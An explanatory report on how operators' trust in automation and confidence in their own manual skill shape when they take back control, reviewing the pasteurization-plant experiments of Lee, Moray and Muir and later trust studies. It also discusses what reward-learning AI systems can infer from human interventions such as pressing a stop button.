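# Trust, Self-Confidence and the Decision to Take Back Manual Control

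## Supervising a machine and taking back control

People who supervise automated machinery can usually switch the automation off and do the job by hand. In a pasteurization plant, for example, an operator might supervise an automatic controller that sets the speed of the pump pushing raw liquid through a heater. If the liquid moves too fast, it comes out too cool to be safe, and if it moves too slowly, it scorches. When the temperature starts to fall, the controller may well correct it within a minute, as it has before, or it may be about to spoil the batch. The operator can set the pump speed manually instead, and might do better than the controller or much worse.

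In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray, two researchers at the University of Illinois, ran experiments with a simulated plant of this kind. They concluded that operators use the automation when they trust it more than they trust their own manual skill, and take over when the reverse holds. This finding also matters for AI systems that treat an operator's intervention as evidence of what the operator wants and adjust their later behaviour to suit. If Lee and Moray were right, the intervention also depends on what the operator believes about the machine and about themselves, and either belief can be mistaken. It is therefore unclear how much such a system can learn about the operator's wishes from an intervention.

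### The supervisor's job

In the control room, a person monitors an automatic controller and can choose to intervene, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. The controller quickly and repeatedly reads the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the pump, all by itself. The supervisor works more slowly, planning, setting the controller's targets, watching, stepping in when necessary and learning from what happened. Power stations, aircraft and ships all use supervisory control to some degree, and a lift attendant who presses "door open" for a passenger still walking up is using a very simple form of it.

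Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis from the Illinois work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, described how automation changes the operator's role. Someone who used to control the process directly now manages the use of different degrees of automatic and manual control. A takeover is a switch from automatic to manual control, and reliance is leaving the process under automatic control. Treating automation as either "on" or "off" is a simplification, because real systems often have many modes and people can rely on them partially. But it makes the problem much easier to think about, and it fits a pump with two settings well enough.

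Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a plant installs an automatic controller because it can do the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. A computer can weigh more variables than a person, and faster, so the operator cannot follow each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The operator therefore has to decide whether to intervene without being able to fully check the controller, and trust plays a large part in that decision.

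### Trust, self-confidence and getting them right

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research up to that time, gives a definition of trust that suits this setting. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be another person or a piece of automation, as long as it acts on the world on the person's behalf. Because the definition refers to goals, trust is specific to a task. An operator can trust the pump controller to hold a temperature and have no view on whether it could schedule maintenance. The definition also requires that something be at stake, so an operator who does not depend on the controller for anything has no occasion to trust or distrust it.

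Lee and See divide the information an operator needs in order to trust a controller into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far, such as how often the controller has let the temperature drop. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the present situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An operator on the first day of the job has no record to judge by and may trust the controller based only on a written description of its purpose. After a year, the same operator has seen plenty of its performance but may still have no idea how it works.

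Self-confidence is the operator's estimate of how well they can do a given task by hand. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) distinguish it from self-efficacy, which they treat as an enduring personality trait. Self-confidence changes from moment to moment, so a generally self-assured person can have very little of it when faced with an unfamiliar pump. The trust–self-confidence difference is trust minus self-confidence. Lee and Moray's rule predicts automatic control when this difference is positive and manual control when it is negative.

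Calibration is how closely trust matches the automation's real ability, or self-confidence the operator's. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust when it falls short. Self-confidence can also be too high or too low. Bainbridge observed that manual skills deteriorate without use, especially timing and judging how hard to push a control, which is a reason to expect operators in automated plants to misjudge their own ability. An operator who ran the pump well five years ago and has only watched a screen since may now be a beginner again, and may have no way to find out except by taking over.

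Poor calibration can lead operators to misuse or disuse automation. Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997, defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with the result. Abuse can itself lead operators into misuse and disuse, but only the latter two describe the operator's choice between automatic and manual control. When the alternative is doing the job by hand, disuse means rejecting automation that would do better, and misuse means relying on automation that would do worse. Lee and See give a real example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper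 mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

It is tempting to equate misuse with too much trust and disuse with too little. Often that will be correct, but the rule compares two quantities, so it cannot be the whole story. Suppose the controller keeps 90 batches in every 100 within limits, and the operator working by hand would manage 80. An operator who puts the controller at 90 and themselves at 95 has perfectly calibrated trust and takes over anyway, at a cost of ten batches in a hundred. That is disuse, and it comes entirely from inflated self-confidence. Another operator overrates both, putting the controller at 98 and themselves at 88. This person is wrong twice and still makes the right choice, because only the sign of the difference counts. (People do not carry trust around as a count of batches, of course. The logic is the same for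 any scale on which they can rate the machine and themselves side by side.)

### From belief to action

This report has so far treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, but researchers have defined trust in at least three incompatible ways. Some define it as an expectation that another party will do as promised. Others define it as a willingness to act. In 1995 the organizational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a definition of this second kind, which became the most widely used: a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Still others identify trust with the act of putting oneself at risk, or with the exposed position that results.

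Lee and See use a framework from the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen that distinguishes beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, in that order. Beliefs are the information a person holds about the matter, and they depend on the person's experience and on what information has been available. Beliefs shape attitudes, which are evaluations with some feeling in them. Attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

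Suppose a control room operator believes that the controller has let the temperature sag twice this week and recovered both times. This belief leads to an attitude of moderate trust with a little unease. The operator then forms an intention to leave the pump alone unless the reading drops another degree. If it does, the operator might switch to manual, or might not because an alarm is sounding across the room.

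Trust, an attitude, is the second step in this scheme. In Lee and See's account, it combines with other things the operator feels or expects, including self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation, to form an intention. Practical obstacles can then keep the operator from acting on that intention. An operator may trust the automation and fully intend to use it but lack the time to set it up, or make a mistake in configuring it. Lee and See therefore say that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

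Gao and Lee apply the same chain to takeovers and give self-confidence an equal place in it. The operator's belief about the automation's capability feeds trust, and their belief about their own capability feeds self-confidence. These two attitudes together produce a preference for automatic or manual control, which serves as the intention, and the resulting behaviour is reliance. An estimate of how well I can do something sounds more like a belief than an attitude, so Gao and Lee separate self-confidence from the underlying belief by having it follow with some delay. An operator can therefore have just seen themselves do badly and not yet feel any less sure. For most purposes the belief and self-confidence can be treated as one, but the lag between them becomes important once performance starts to change.

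Researchers need to distinguish trust from reliance partly so that they can test Lee and Moray's rule. If trust meant leaving the automation on, then "operators leave the automation on when they trust it" would be true by definition, and no experiment could count for or against it. Researchers therefore have to measure trust and self-confidence separately from whether the automation is on. Lee did this directly, by asking operators to rate both and separately recording how they divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers.

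The other reason is that reliance can change while trust stays the same. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge gives no further detail, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but the operators' trust in the automation probably did not depend on whether a manager was there. More plausibly, they preferred to run the plant themselves, for reasons Bainbridge goes on to discuss: monitoring is boring, carries heavy responsibility and gives no chance to practise, and manual skill is a large part of a worker's standing among colleagues. If so, anyone who judged trust only by whether the automation was on would have recorded changes in trust that did not happen.

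Operators can also take manual control to learn something. Lee and See note that operators sometimes knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the system behaves, and that this can also affect whether they intervene or delegate. An operator who runs the pump manually for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon may be checking whether they still have the skill, so the takeover doesn't show that the automatic controller did anything wrong.

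### What a learning machine sees

Many AI systems choose their actions by trying to get a high reward, a numerical score that stands for what the person wants from the machine's behaviour. For the pasteurization plant, a programmer might award points for each litre at the right temperature and deduct points for each litre that scorches. Writing such a score by hand is hard. The programmer has to decide how many scorched litres are as bad as one litre that could make somebody ill, and how to count the cost of heating and the wear on the pump. A score that leaves something out will steer the machine towards behaviour nobody wanted. In reward learning, the machine instead estimates the reward from what people do or say. It starts with many candidate scores and favours those under which the person's conduct would make sense.

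A person's decision to take over seems informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a typical paper on how to interpret many kinds of human behaviour as informative, treats switching a robot off as a choice between courses of events.

A person with a stop button can let the robot continue with its plan or press the button, after which the robot does nothing more. If the person presses it, and people choose roughly in line with what they want, the robot should conclude that its plan had a very low reward and avoid similar plans in future.

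That inference goes straight from the last link of Fishbein and Ajzen's chain to the person's goals, and it can fail in the control room. Two operators might both switch the pump to manual as the temperature sags. The first knows that the controller would have recovered within a minute, but will not accept even a minute of under-heated liquid. The second would accept that minute, but takes over because of a mistaken belief that the controller has jammed. A learner that treats both takeovers as a low score for the controller's plan interprets the first operator correctly. But it learns from the second to avoid every small dip in temperature, perhaps by running the pump slower and scorching more of the product, which that operator never wanted.

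## The pasteurization-plant experiments and the rule they produced

Lee and Moray's rule came from several years of work on one small simulated dairy. It began with Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in Moray's earlier group at the University of Toronto. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review written for Europe's air traffic control agency, traces experimental research on trust in machines back to Muir's thesis. Muir wanted to know what people mean when they say they trust a machine, and whether that trust determines how much they use it. Lee and Moray later concluded that trust only partly explained use.

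### Running the plant

Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes Muir's simulation, which Lee rebuilt to repeat one of the experiments. (Jieun Lee, at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, is not the John Lee who worked with Moray.) In the simulation, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve that sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again.

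The operator tries to pasteurize as much of the raw milk as possible. Slowing the pump gives the heater longer to work on each litre, but milk keeps arriving and the main vat fills up. Speeding up the pump drains the vat, and in the rebuilt plant an empty vat shut everything down. On manual, the operator types in a target pump speed and has to keep revising it. On automatic, the pump matches the rate at which milk arrives, which keeps the vat's level steady and frees the operator to look after the heater.

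In the rebuilt plant, only the pump had an automatic mode. Lee and Moray's version gave the operator more choice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes it as having two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could set to automatic or manual, for eight possible combinations. An operator who was dissatisfied with one pump could run it by hand without changing the other settings, so the experimenters got three separate records of reliance from each person.

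Lee and Moray measured trust by asking operators questions after each trial, such as "Overall, how much do you trust the system?", which they answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Muir had used a longer questionnaire. Operators marked points on lines to show how much they trusted the pump to respond accurately, its display, and the pump overall. They also rated the pump on six qualities, including competence and predictability.

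Lee and See call a simulation like this a microworld, meaning a version of a real system that keeps the essentials but is simple enough for a controlled experiment. Danger is hard to reproduce in a microworld. Jieun Lee's participants earned the same fee however much milk they burned, so they were "vulnerable" to the pump only in a weak sense, although interviews afterwards showed that they cared a good deal about their scores.

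### Muir's account of trust

Muir borrowed from research on trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had argued that trusting someone involves expecting that the natural and moral order will persist, that the person is technically competent, and that they will meet their responsibilities, putting others' interests first where duty requires it. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described how trust deepens in close relationships. In their account, it starts from predictability, because the other person keeps acting in the same way. It then comes to rest on dependability, a judgment about what the person is like rather than about particular acts. Finally it becomes faith, which extends to situations the two people have never faced together.

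Muir combined the two accounts and applied them to machines. A new operator would first learn that the pump does the same thing in the same circumstances, then come to regard it as dependable, and eventually have faith that it would cope with conditions it had not yet faced. If Muir was right about this order, ratings of predictability should track overall trust best at the beginning, and ratings of faith should do so at the end.

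Muir and Moray (1996) tested the account in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. They could introduce an error in the pump's control, so that the pump ran at a different speed from the one requested, or in its display, so that the pump ran correctly but showed the wrong speed. The distinction is useful because a display error need not spoil any milk. Either kind of error could be constant or vary unpredictably.

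The order was the reverse of what was expected: faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See suggest that this happened because operators had read a description of the automation's purpose, and could have faith in that purpose before they had seen the automation work. They conclude that Muir's three qualities are different kinds of grounds for trust, which operators can acquire in whatever order the information arrives rather than in fixed stages.

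Muir and Moray got a clearer answer about what trust consists of. Operators based their ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. When a pump had a poor display, operators also trusted its control less, even when the control was fine, but they did not become more suspicious of other, independent equipment. This spread of distrust within a component is bad for calibration, since operators may override a good controller because of a bad gauge.

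Muir and Moray also found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators left the automation running when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they didn't. They also monitored it more closely the less they trusted it, a result Lee later repeated in the fourth of the dissertation's experiments. This result is helpful because it shows that trust influences monitoring as well as use, as expected. An operator who leaves the pump on automatic but checks it every few seconds is relying on it without much trust, which a record of the pump's mode alone would miss.

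### A replication three decades later

Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with twelve male students but had to drop three who let the main vat run empty. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither Muir's predicted order nor the reversed one appeared. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust from the first use of the automatic pump to the experiment proper. Responsibility, which here meant doing the task the pump was designed for, also displaced competence, predicting trust better in eight of the nine combinations of control and display errors.

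I would not rely much on either the new ranking or the old one. The questionnaire item for dependability is how far the operator can count on the pump to do its job, and the item for overall trust is how far the operator trusts the pump. These are nearly the same question, so it is unsurprising that ratings of dependability accounted for around 90% of the variation in ratings of trust. Competence ("perform its function properly") and responsibility ("perform the task it was designed to do") are also hard to tell apart, and their ratings correlated at 0.79. With nine people, small differences in how they read the wording could decide which quality ranks first. Both experiments do support the broader point that operators trust a pump that they think does its job.

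The difference in behaviour is more striking. Muir and Moray's operators kept the pump on automatic about 12% of the time, and Jieun Lee's about 64%. Jieun Lee suggests two explanations. One is that automation was far more familiar in 2018, when the new experiment took place, than in 1989. The other is that manual control was hard enough to undermine the students' self-confidence in the first practice sessions. In interviews, participants said they had expected the automatic pump to score better than they could. That fits Lee and Moray's rule, but the experiment included no ratings of self-confidence, so the second explanation remains a guess. Cultural differences and different default settings in the rebuilt plant could also have contributed.

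Operators also varied widely around the 64% average. Three of the nine used only the automatic pump, and another three used only manual control. The manual group rated their trust in the pump somewhat lower than the automatic group did, but with three people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all nine operators and all their runs, the correlation between trust and time on automatic was 0.31, which means that about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in one was associated with variation in the other.

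The open-science group FORRT records this study as a failure in its atlas of replications. That seems fair for the account of how trust develops. Trust did again correlate with use in the expected direction, but much more weakly than Muir and Moray's "high" correlation would suggest, and it left most of the differences in use unexplained.

### Sixty trials with a faulty pump

Lee and Moray had encountered that gap long before. In an experiment they published in 1992, each operator completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Yang and colleagues recount that trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply at each fault.

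Lee and Moray wanted to describe this movement as well as its causes. They used a regression to identify what changed trust, and then a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from the values before it. They called the result a trust transfer function, after the control engineer's term for a rule that turns a changing input into a changing output. Here the inputs were the plant's output of pasteurized milk and the occurrence of faults, and the output was trust. Stripped to its core, the model has this form:

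trust now = *a* × trust on the last trial + *b* × milk produced − *c* × fault + unexplained variation

The fault term is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise, and the data determine the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. If *a* were zero, operators would judge the plant afresh on every trial. If it lies between zero and one, a fault's effect on trust fades gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust has settled at 7, a fault lowers it by 3 points and *a* is 0.6. Trust drops to 4 on the faulty trial. If the plant then works normally, the shortfall shrinks to 1.8 points, then about 1.1, then about 0.6 over the next three trials. The operator is still a little wary of the pump after three normal trials. Lee reported an effect of this kind in the first of the dissertation's four experiments, with the impact of faults spread over several trials.

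Lee and Moray could describe trust fairly well, but they could not use it to predict what the operators did. A later review lists the correlations between trust and use of automation in this experiment as −.17 to −.23. The minus sign may only reflect the scoring method, but the correlations are small either way.

An operator's trust in the automatic controller concerns only one of two options. A fall in trust from 8 to 5 does not show whether the operator would do better to take over, because that also depends on how good the operator is at manual control. The fault in this experiment was in the pump, and a pump that responds inaccurately may interfere with a person typing in target speeds as much as it interferes with the automatic controller. An operator who sees this could lose a lot of trust in the controller and still have no reason to switch to manual control.

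Lee and Moray examined the operators' responses to the faults in detail and proposed that the choice between manual and automatic control depended on self-confidence as well as trust. They drew this idea from the 1992 experiment's data, so they couldn't use the same experiment to test it. They needed new operators who would rate both their trust and their self-confidence.

### Adding self-confidence

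In the second experiment of Lee's dissertation, whose results Lee and Moray published as a journal article in 1994, operators ran the same kind of plant with three automatic controllers. They rated both their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Trust combined with self-confidence did correspond to how they divided the work between the controllers and themselves.

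The relation between the trust–self-confidence difference and the use of automation was S-shaped. Lee and Moray described it with a logit function, a standard curve for turning a score that can take any value into a proportion between 0 and 1. If *D* stands for trust minus self-confidence, the curve is:

proportion of automatic control = 1 / (1 + e^−(*k* + *mD*))

The weight *m* sets how steep the curve is, and *k* shifts it to one side. For example, if *k* is 0 and *m* is 1, an operator who trusts the controller as much as themselves uses it half the time. One point of extra trust raises this to 73%, and three points raise it to 95%. A fourth point adds only 3 percentage points, because there is hardly any manual control left to give up. A one-point fall in trust can therefore greatly change a wavering operator's behaviour but barely affect a committed operator's. This is another reason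 a plain correlation between trust and use can look weak.

The constant *k* allows for a preference that doesn't depend on the latest ratings. If *k* is −2 and *m* is still 1, the operator's trust in the controller must exceed their self-confidence by two points before they use it half the time. Some people do seem to favor manual or automatic control in this way, and Lee included such preferences in the next model.

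### What the 60.9% to 86.5% measures

The S-curve treats each trial as if it stood alone. Lee therefore also fitted a time-series model of the use of automation, of a type known as ARMAV, for autoregressive moving average vector. Leaving out its finer details, it predicts use like this:

use now = *p* × use on the last trial + *q* × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + unexplained variation

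This model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers, depending on the controller. Variance measures how widely use was scattered around its average. The model's fit was very good for a psychological experiment. The third experiment in the dissertation repeated the finding under different fault conditions.

These figures reflect all three terms in the model, which are the trust–self-confidence difference, past use and individual bias, so they don't show how much of the behaviour the difference alone explains. Some students in Jieun Lee's replication never used the automatic pump, and others never turned it off. Their next trial could be predicted from their last, so a model that includes past use would score very highly on them even if their trust ratings were random. The individual bias term would have much the same effect, since it gives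 each operator a standing tendency towards automatic or manual control.

Measuring how much the difference between trust and self-confidence contributes would require fitting the model with and without it, and the published range is for the full model. The difference could contribute a good deal less than 60.9%, though the effects attributed to past use and bias may include more than habit. Suppose an operator switches to automatic on trial 30 because trust has overtaken self-confidence, and then leaves it there. The model can attribute the choice on trial 31 to past use, even though it resulted from the comparison the operator made on trial 30.

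The bias term also appears to reflect something real, since the biases that the model estimated in Lee's third experiment corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. A person who dislikes automation on principle will use this pump less than their opinion of it would suggest. General attitudes to automation therefore help determine who takes over, alongside the two ratings in the rule.

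### The rule, stated exactly

With both ratings on the same scale, the rule predicts automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence and manual control when trust is lower. It makes no prediction when the two are equal. The S-curve replaces this strict rule with a tendency that strengthens as the difference grows.

The rule compares operators' trust in the controller with their confidence in themselves, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. It uses only the difference between the two ratings, so an operator who gives the controller 9 and themselves 8 should behave like one who gives the controller 3 and themselves 2. Yet the second operator expects trouble whether the pump is on manual or automatic, and in a real plant might want to call an engineer or stop production. The rule doesn't cover those options because the experiments gave operators only two ways to control each piece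 of equipment.

Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that a 7 for trust means the same as a 7 for self-confidence, which isn't guaranteed. People who are modest about their own skill, or who rate machines generously, will produce positive differences that don't reflect a real preference. The individual bias term in Lee's model can absorb some of this effect, which is another reason to interpret that term carefully.

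The choice of mode may have influenced the ratings, although the rule is naturally read as saying that the ratings lead to the choice. Operators gave their ratings after each trial, when they already knew which mode they had used and how it had gone. An operator who has just run the pump by hand may rate their manual skill more highly because of the practice, or because they want their choice to look sensible. A time-series model helps by tracking the order of events, but it can't fully rule out this effect.

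Lee's model also predicts how much an operator uses each controller during a trial, but not when the operator takes over. Gao and Lee later modeled the switch itself. Experiments in other settings have supported the rule less strongly than the pasteurization-plant experiments did.

Even if the rule were perfect, an observer could learn little from a takeover alone. The observer could infer that the operator's self-confidence had come to exceed their trust, but not whether trust had collapsed after a fault or the operator had become better at running the pump. Lee and Moray could tell such cases apart only because they had asked for separate ratings of trust and self-confidence.

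Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, compared faults that disabled automatic control with disturbances that made manual control difficult. Operators switched to manual when automatic control became impossible, but very few switched to automatic when manual control became difficult. The rest continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the plant.

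Effort doesn't explain why operators stayed on manual, since engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as entering a manual command. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. The rule could still hold if these operators' self-confidence stayed high while the plant was failing, perhaps because they blamed the disturbance rather than their own handling of it. Or they may have come to trust the controller more than themselves but kept controlling the pump manually, which would make the rule's prediction wrong. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that the decisions to take over and to hand back control need separate study, and that an operator who is still on manual may have stopped comparing the two options some time ago.

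## What raises and lowers trust and self-confidence

Under Lee and Moray's rule, either a fall in trust or a rise in self-confidence can lead a person to take back manual control. Since their 1992 study, which tracked trust in a pump over time, experimenters have mostly used smaller tasks in which a machine gives advice and the person accepts or rejects it. These tasks don't involve continuous control of a plant, but a person can make dozens of decisions in half an hour, and the experimenter can record separately whether the person was right and whether the machine was.

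### What one success or failure does to trust

Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each. Later, on each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, and then received a recommendation from an automated aid. They could keep or change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the experimenters converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

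Two of the combinations occurred too rarely to analyse the average change in trust. People almost never abandoned a correct answer when the aid gave the same one, or rejected the aid when it made the same mistake they had.

| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
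| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust rose after every kind of success and fell after every kind of failure, but the falls were about three times as large. Someone who was right from start to finish gained 1.2 points of trust when the aid agreed and lost 3.7 when it didn't.

The size of these changes did not differ significantly between the three groups, but average trust still ended at 57, 74 and 82 because a less reliable aid failed more often. An aid with 70% reliability has just over two successes for each failure, which is too few to restore the lost trust, compared with nine at 90% reliability.

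Earlier researchers had also found that failures affect trust more than successes do, but their studies included very few failures. In 2012, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch gave people 20 good experiences with an automated system and only one or two bad ones, and trust dropped sharply after the bad ones. Surprise at a rare failure might explain that drop, but it can't fully explain why failures matter more, because Yang and colleagues' least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40.

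Part of the asymmetry may be sensible. Suppose an operator has seen the pump controller handle 18 disturbances out of 20, and estimates its reliability at 90%. One more success raises the estimate to 19 out of 21, or 90.5%. One more failure lowers it to 18 out of 21, or 85.7%. The operator is only counting successes, but the failure changes the estimate nine times as much because the operator already expected the controller to succeed.

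But people don't seem to be only counting successes and failures. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, the same arithmetic makes a failure count 2.3 times as much as a success, so someone who only counted should react very differently to a 70% aid and a 90% aid. Yang and colleagues found no clear difference of that kind. They also found that trust depended on the outcome. When people were right at first and the aid was wrong, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In a plant, it would lead operators to partly forgive a controller whose faults they always catch in time.

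Averages also hide differences between people. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported rises and falls in their trust during the search. The researchers then fitted a model like Lee and Moray's to each person, but with separate weights for periods when the robots performed well and badly.

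About a third of the supervisors were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, about 8% showed the opposite pattern, and the remaining 59% fell in between. The researchers sorted people by how long trust persisted, not by how strongly performance affected it. Even in the model for the middle group, bad performance had about 2.7 times the weight of good performance, so the asymmetry looks common but not universal. It may be possible to tell in advance who will show it. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a decision tree that sorts people into types of trust dynamics with 70% accuracy.

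### When a machine improves or gets worse

The reliability of real controllers changes over time. Engineers tune them, sensors drift, and AI systems may improve with more examples. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested how trust follows such changes over 300 trials.

The 98 participants judged whether a briefly displayed image contained more blue or more orange. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. Before each image, an automated system recommended an answer. For one group, the system's reliability began at 50%, no better than chance, and rose by 10 percentage points every 50 trials until it reached 100%. For the other group, it began at 100% and fell to 50% in the same steps. Every ten trials, participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability from 0 to 100. They received no feedback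 on whether they or the system had been right.

Trust fell in both groups. Trust in the declining system stayed high for a while and then dropped, following reliability with a delay. Trust in the improving system fell steadily, even as the recommendations became perfect. The participants' answers grew more accurate over the same period, which suggests they were still following some of the recommendations, though the experiment didn't measure reliance directly.

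Rittenberg and colleagues suspected that starting at 50% reliability lowers trust in a system too far for it to recover. So they tested another 49 people with a system that started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. This time trust rose for the first four blocks and then levelled off. They recommend that designers make automation about 70% reliable before anyone uses it. This is consistent with a 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which estimated that automation starts to help people at around 70% reliability.

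The recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence for that number is thin. In the first block, people with the 70% system trusted it less than people with the 50% system trusted theirs. If a bad start destroys trust, the group with the worse start should have given lower ratings. The experimenters also recruited the 70% group later instead of assigning people at random to the two starting points. The experiments do show that people can trust the same perfect system to quite different degrees depending on what came before it. An operator may distrust a newly repaired pump controller because of how it performed before the repair.

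### What moves self-confidence

Far fewer experimenters have tracked self-confidence from one attempt to the next. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023), in which 340 people played a computer game online. In each of ten rounds, players used the mouse to steer a penguin past six obstacles as quickly as they could. Before each round they could turn on an "automation assistant", which made the penguin respond either more or less strongly to the mouse. This could help or hinder them, depending on how they played. After each round, players rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

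Collisions were strongly associated with lower self-confidence. Compared with a clean round, self-confidence was 7.5 points lower with one collision, 15 points lower with two and 23 points lower with four. Practice had a much smaller effect, raising self-confidence by about half a point per round when collisions and the other measured factors stayed the same. Practice alone would take about 15 rounds to offset one collision, but players would recover faster than that because they would also crash less. Over the ten rounds, performance and self-confidence both rose on average.

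These figures come from a regression that pools everyone's rounds, so they partly compare good players with bad ones. Some of the 7.5 points may reflect clumsy players crashing more and knowing they are clumsy. But the same analysis found no reliable connection between collisions and *trust*. The players were holding the mouse whether or not the assistant was on, and they seem to have blamed themselves for the crashes. Self-confidence was also about 5 points lower in rounds with the assistant on, perhaps because unsure players turned it on more often, or because succeeding with help gives less reason for confidence.

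An operator's own performance is the obvious influence on self-confidence, but the machine's performance could matter too. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh tested this in *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks* (2000), using a simulation based on a real heat exchanger. The study concerned emergencies in which there may be no time to consult the operator. Different operators worked with automation of different reliability, and those with more reliable automation trusted it more, but its reliability had no relationship with their confidence in themselves. The same researchers had earlier studied trust in automation that can take over the decision when time is short, in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999).

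That would be expected if trust depends on how well the system performs and self-confidence depends on the operator's own ability. A controller that misdiagnoses a leak doesn't make the operator worse at finding leaks. Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment is consistent with this, since self-confidence followed a similar course whether the system was improving or declining.

However, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* that people can become less confident in themselves when the machine becomes less reliable. Wiegmann and colleagues had reported the same in 2001, and also found that self-confidence rose when reliability improved. One possible reason is that people who follow a machine's advice share in its successes and failures, and may take them personally. Rittenberg and colleagues' participants never found out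 how they had done, so they had no results to take personally. This is only a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it by varying the feedback and the machine's reliability together.

The disagreement affects predictions about takeovers. Suppose an operator rates their trust in the controller at 7 and their self-confidence at 6, and the controller starts to fail. If trust drops by 2 and self-confidence doesn't change, the difference goes from +1 to −1 and the rule predicts a takeover. If the failures also lower self-confidence by 2, the difference stays at +1 and the rule predicts that the operator will leave the failing controller in charge.

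### Whether the two are independent

Yang and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating trust and self-confidence as independent. They base this on the picture experiment, in which trust rose more after the aid was right if the person's own first answer had been wrong. When both the aid and the final answer were wrong, trust fell more if the person's first answer had been right, although this difference was only marginally significant (p = .07). People's own performance therefore affected how much their trust changed. Since self-confidence usually rises with ability, Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably connected to trust.

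The conclusion is plausible, but the last step is indirect because they compared trust with whether each first answer was correct, not with how confident the person felt about it. It is also unclear what "independent" rules out. Two quantities can influence each other and still be worth measuring separately, as height and weight are. Lee and Moray's rule requires trust and self-confidence to be distinguishable, so that one can change by more than the other, but they can still be correlated.

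A more serious problem for the rule is that people may already be comparing the aid with themselves when they rate their trust in it. They may be doing so if they trust an aid more for correcting their mistakes than for agreeing with their right answers, since only a correction changes the result. Subtracting self-confidence from such a rating would count the operator's own ability twice.

Self-confidence may also affect how well people can judge a machine. In both of Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, trust followed the system's reliability more closely in people with higher self-confidence. Without feedback, participants could check a recommendation only against what they thought they had seen. Someone who feels sure that the image was mostly blue can conclude that "orange" was a mistake, but someone who has no idea cannot tell. Similarly, an operator who has lost confidence in running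 the pump by hand may also be unable to notice that the controller has got better or worse.

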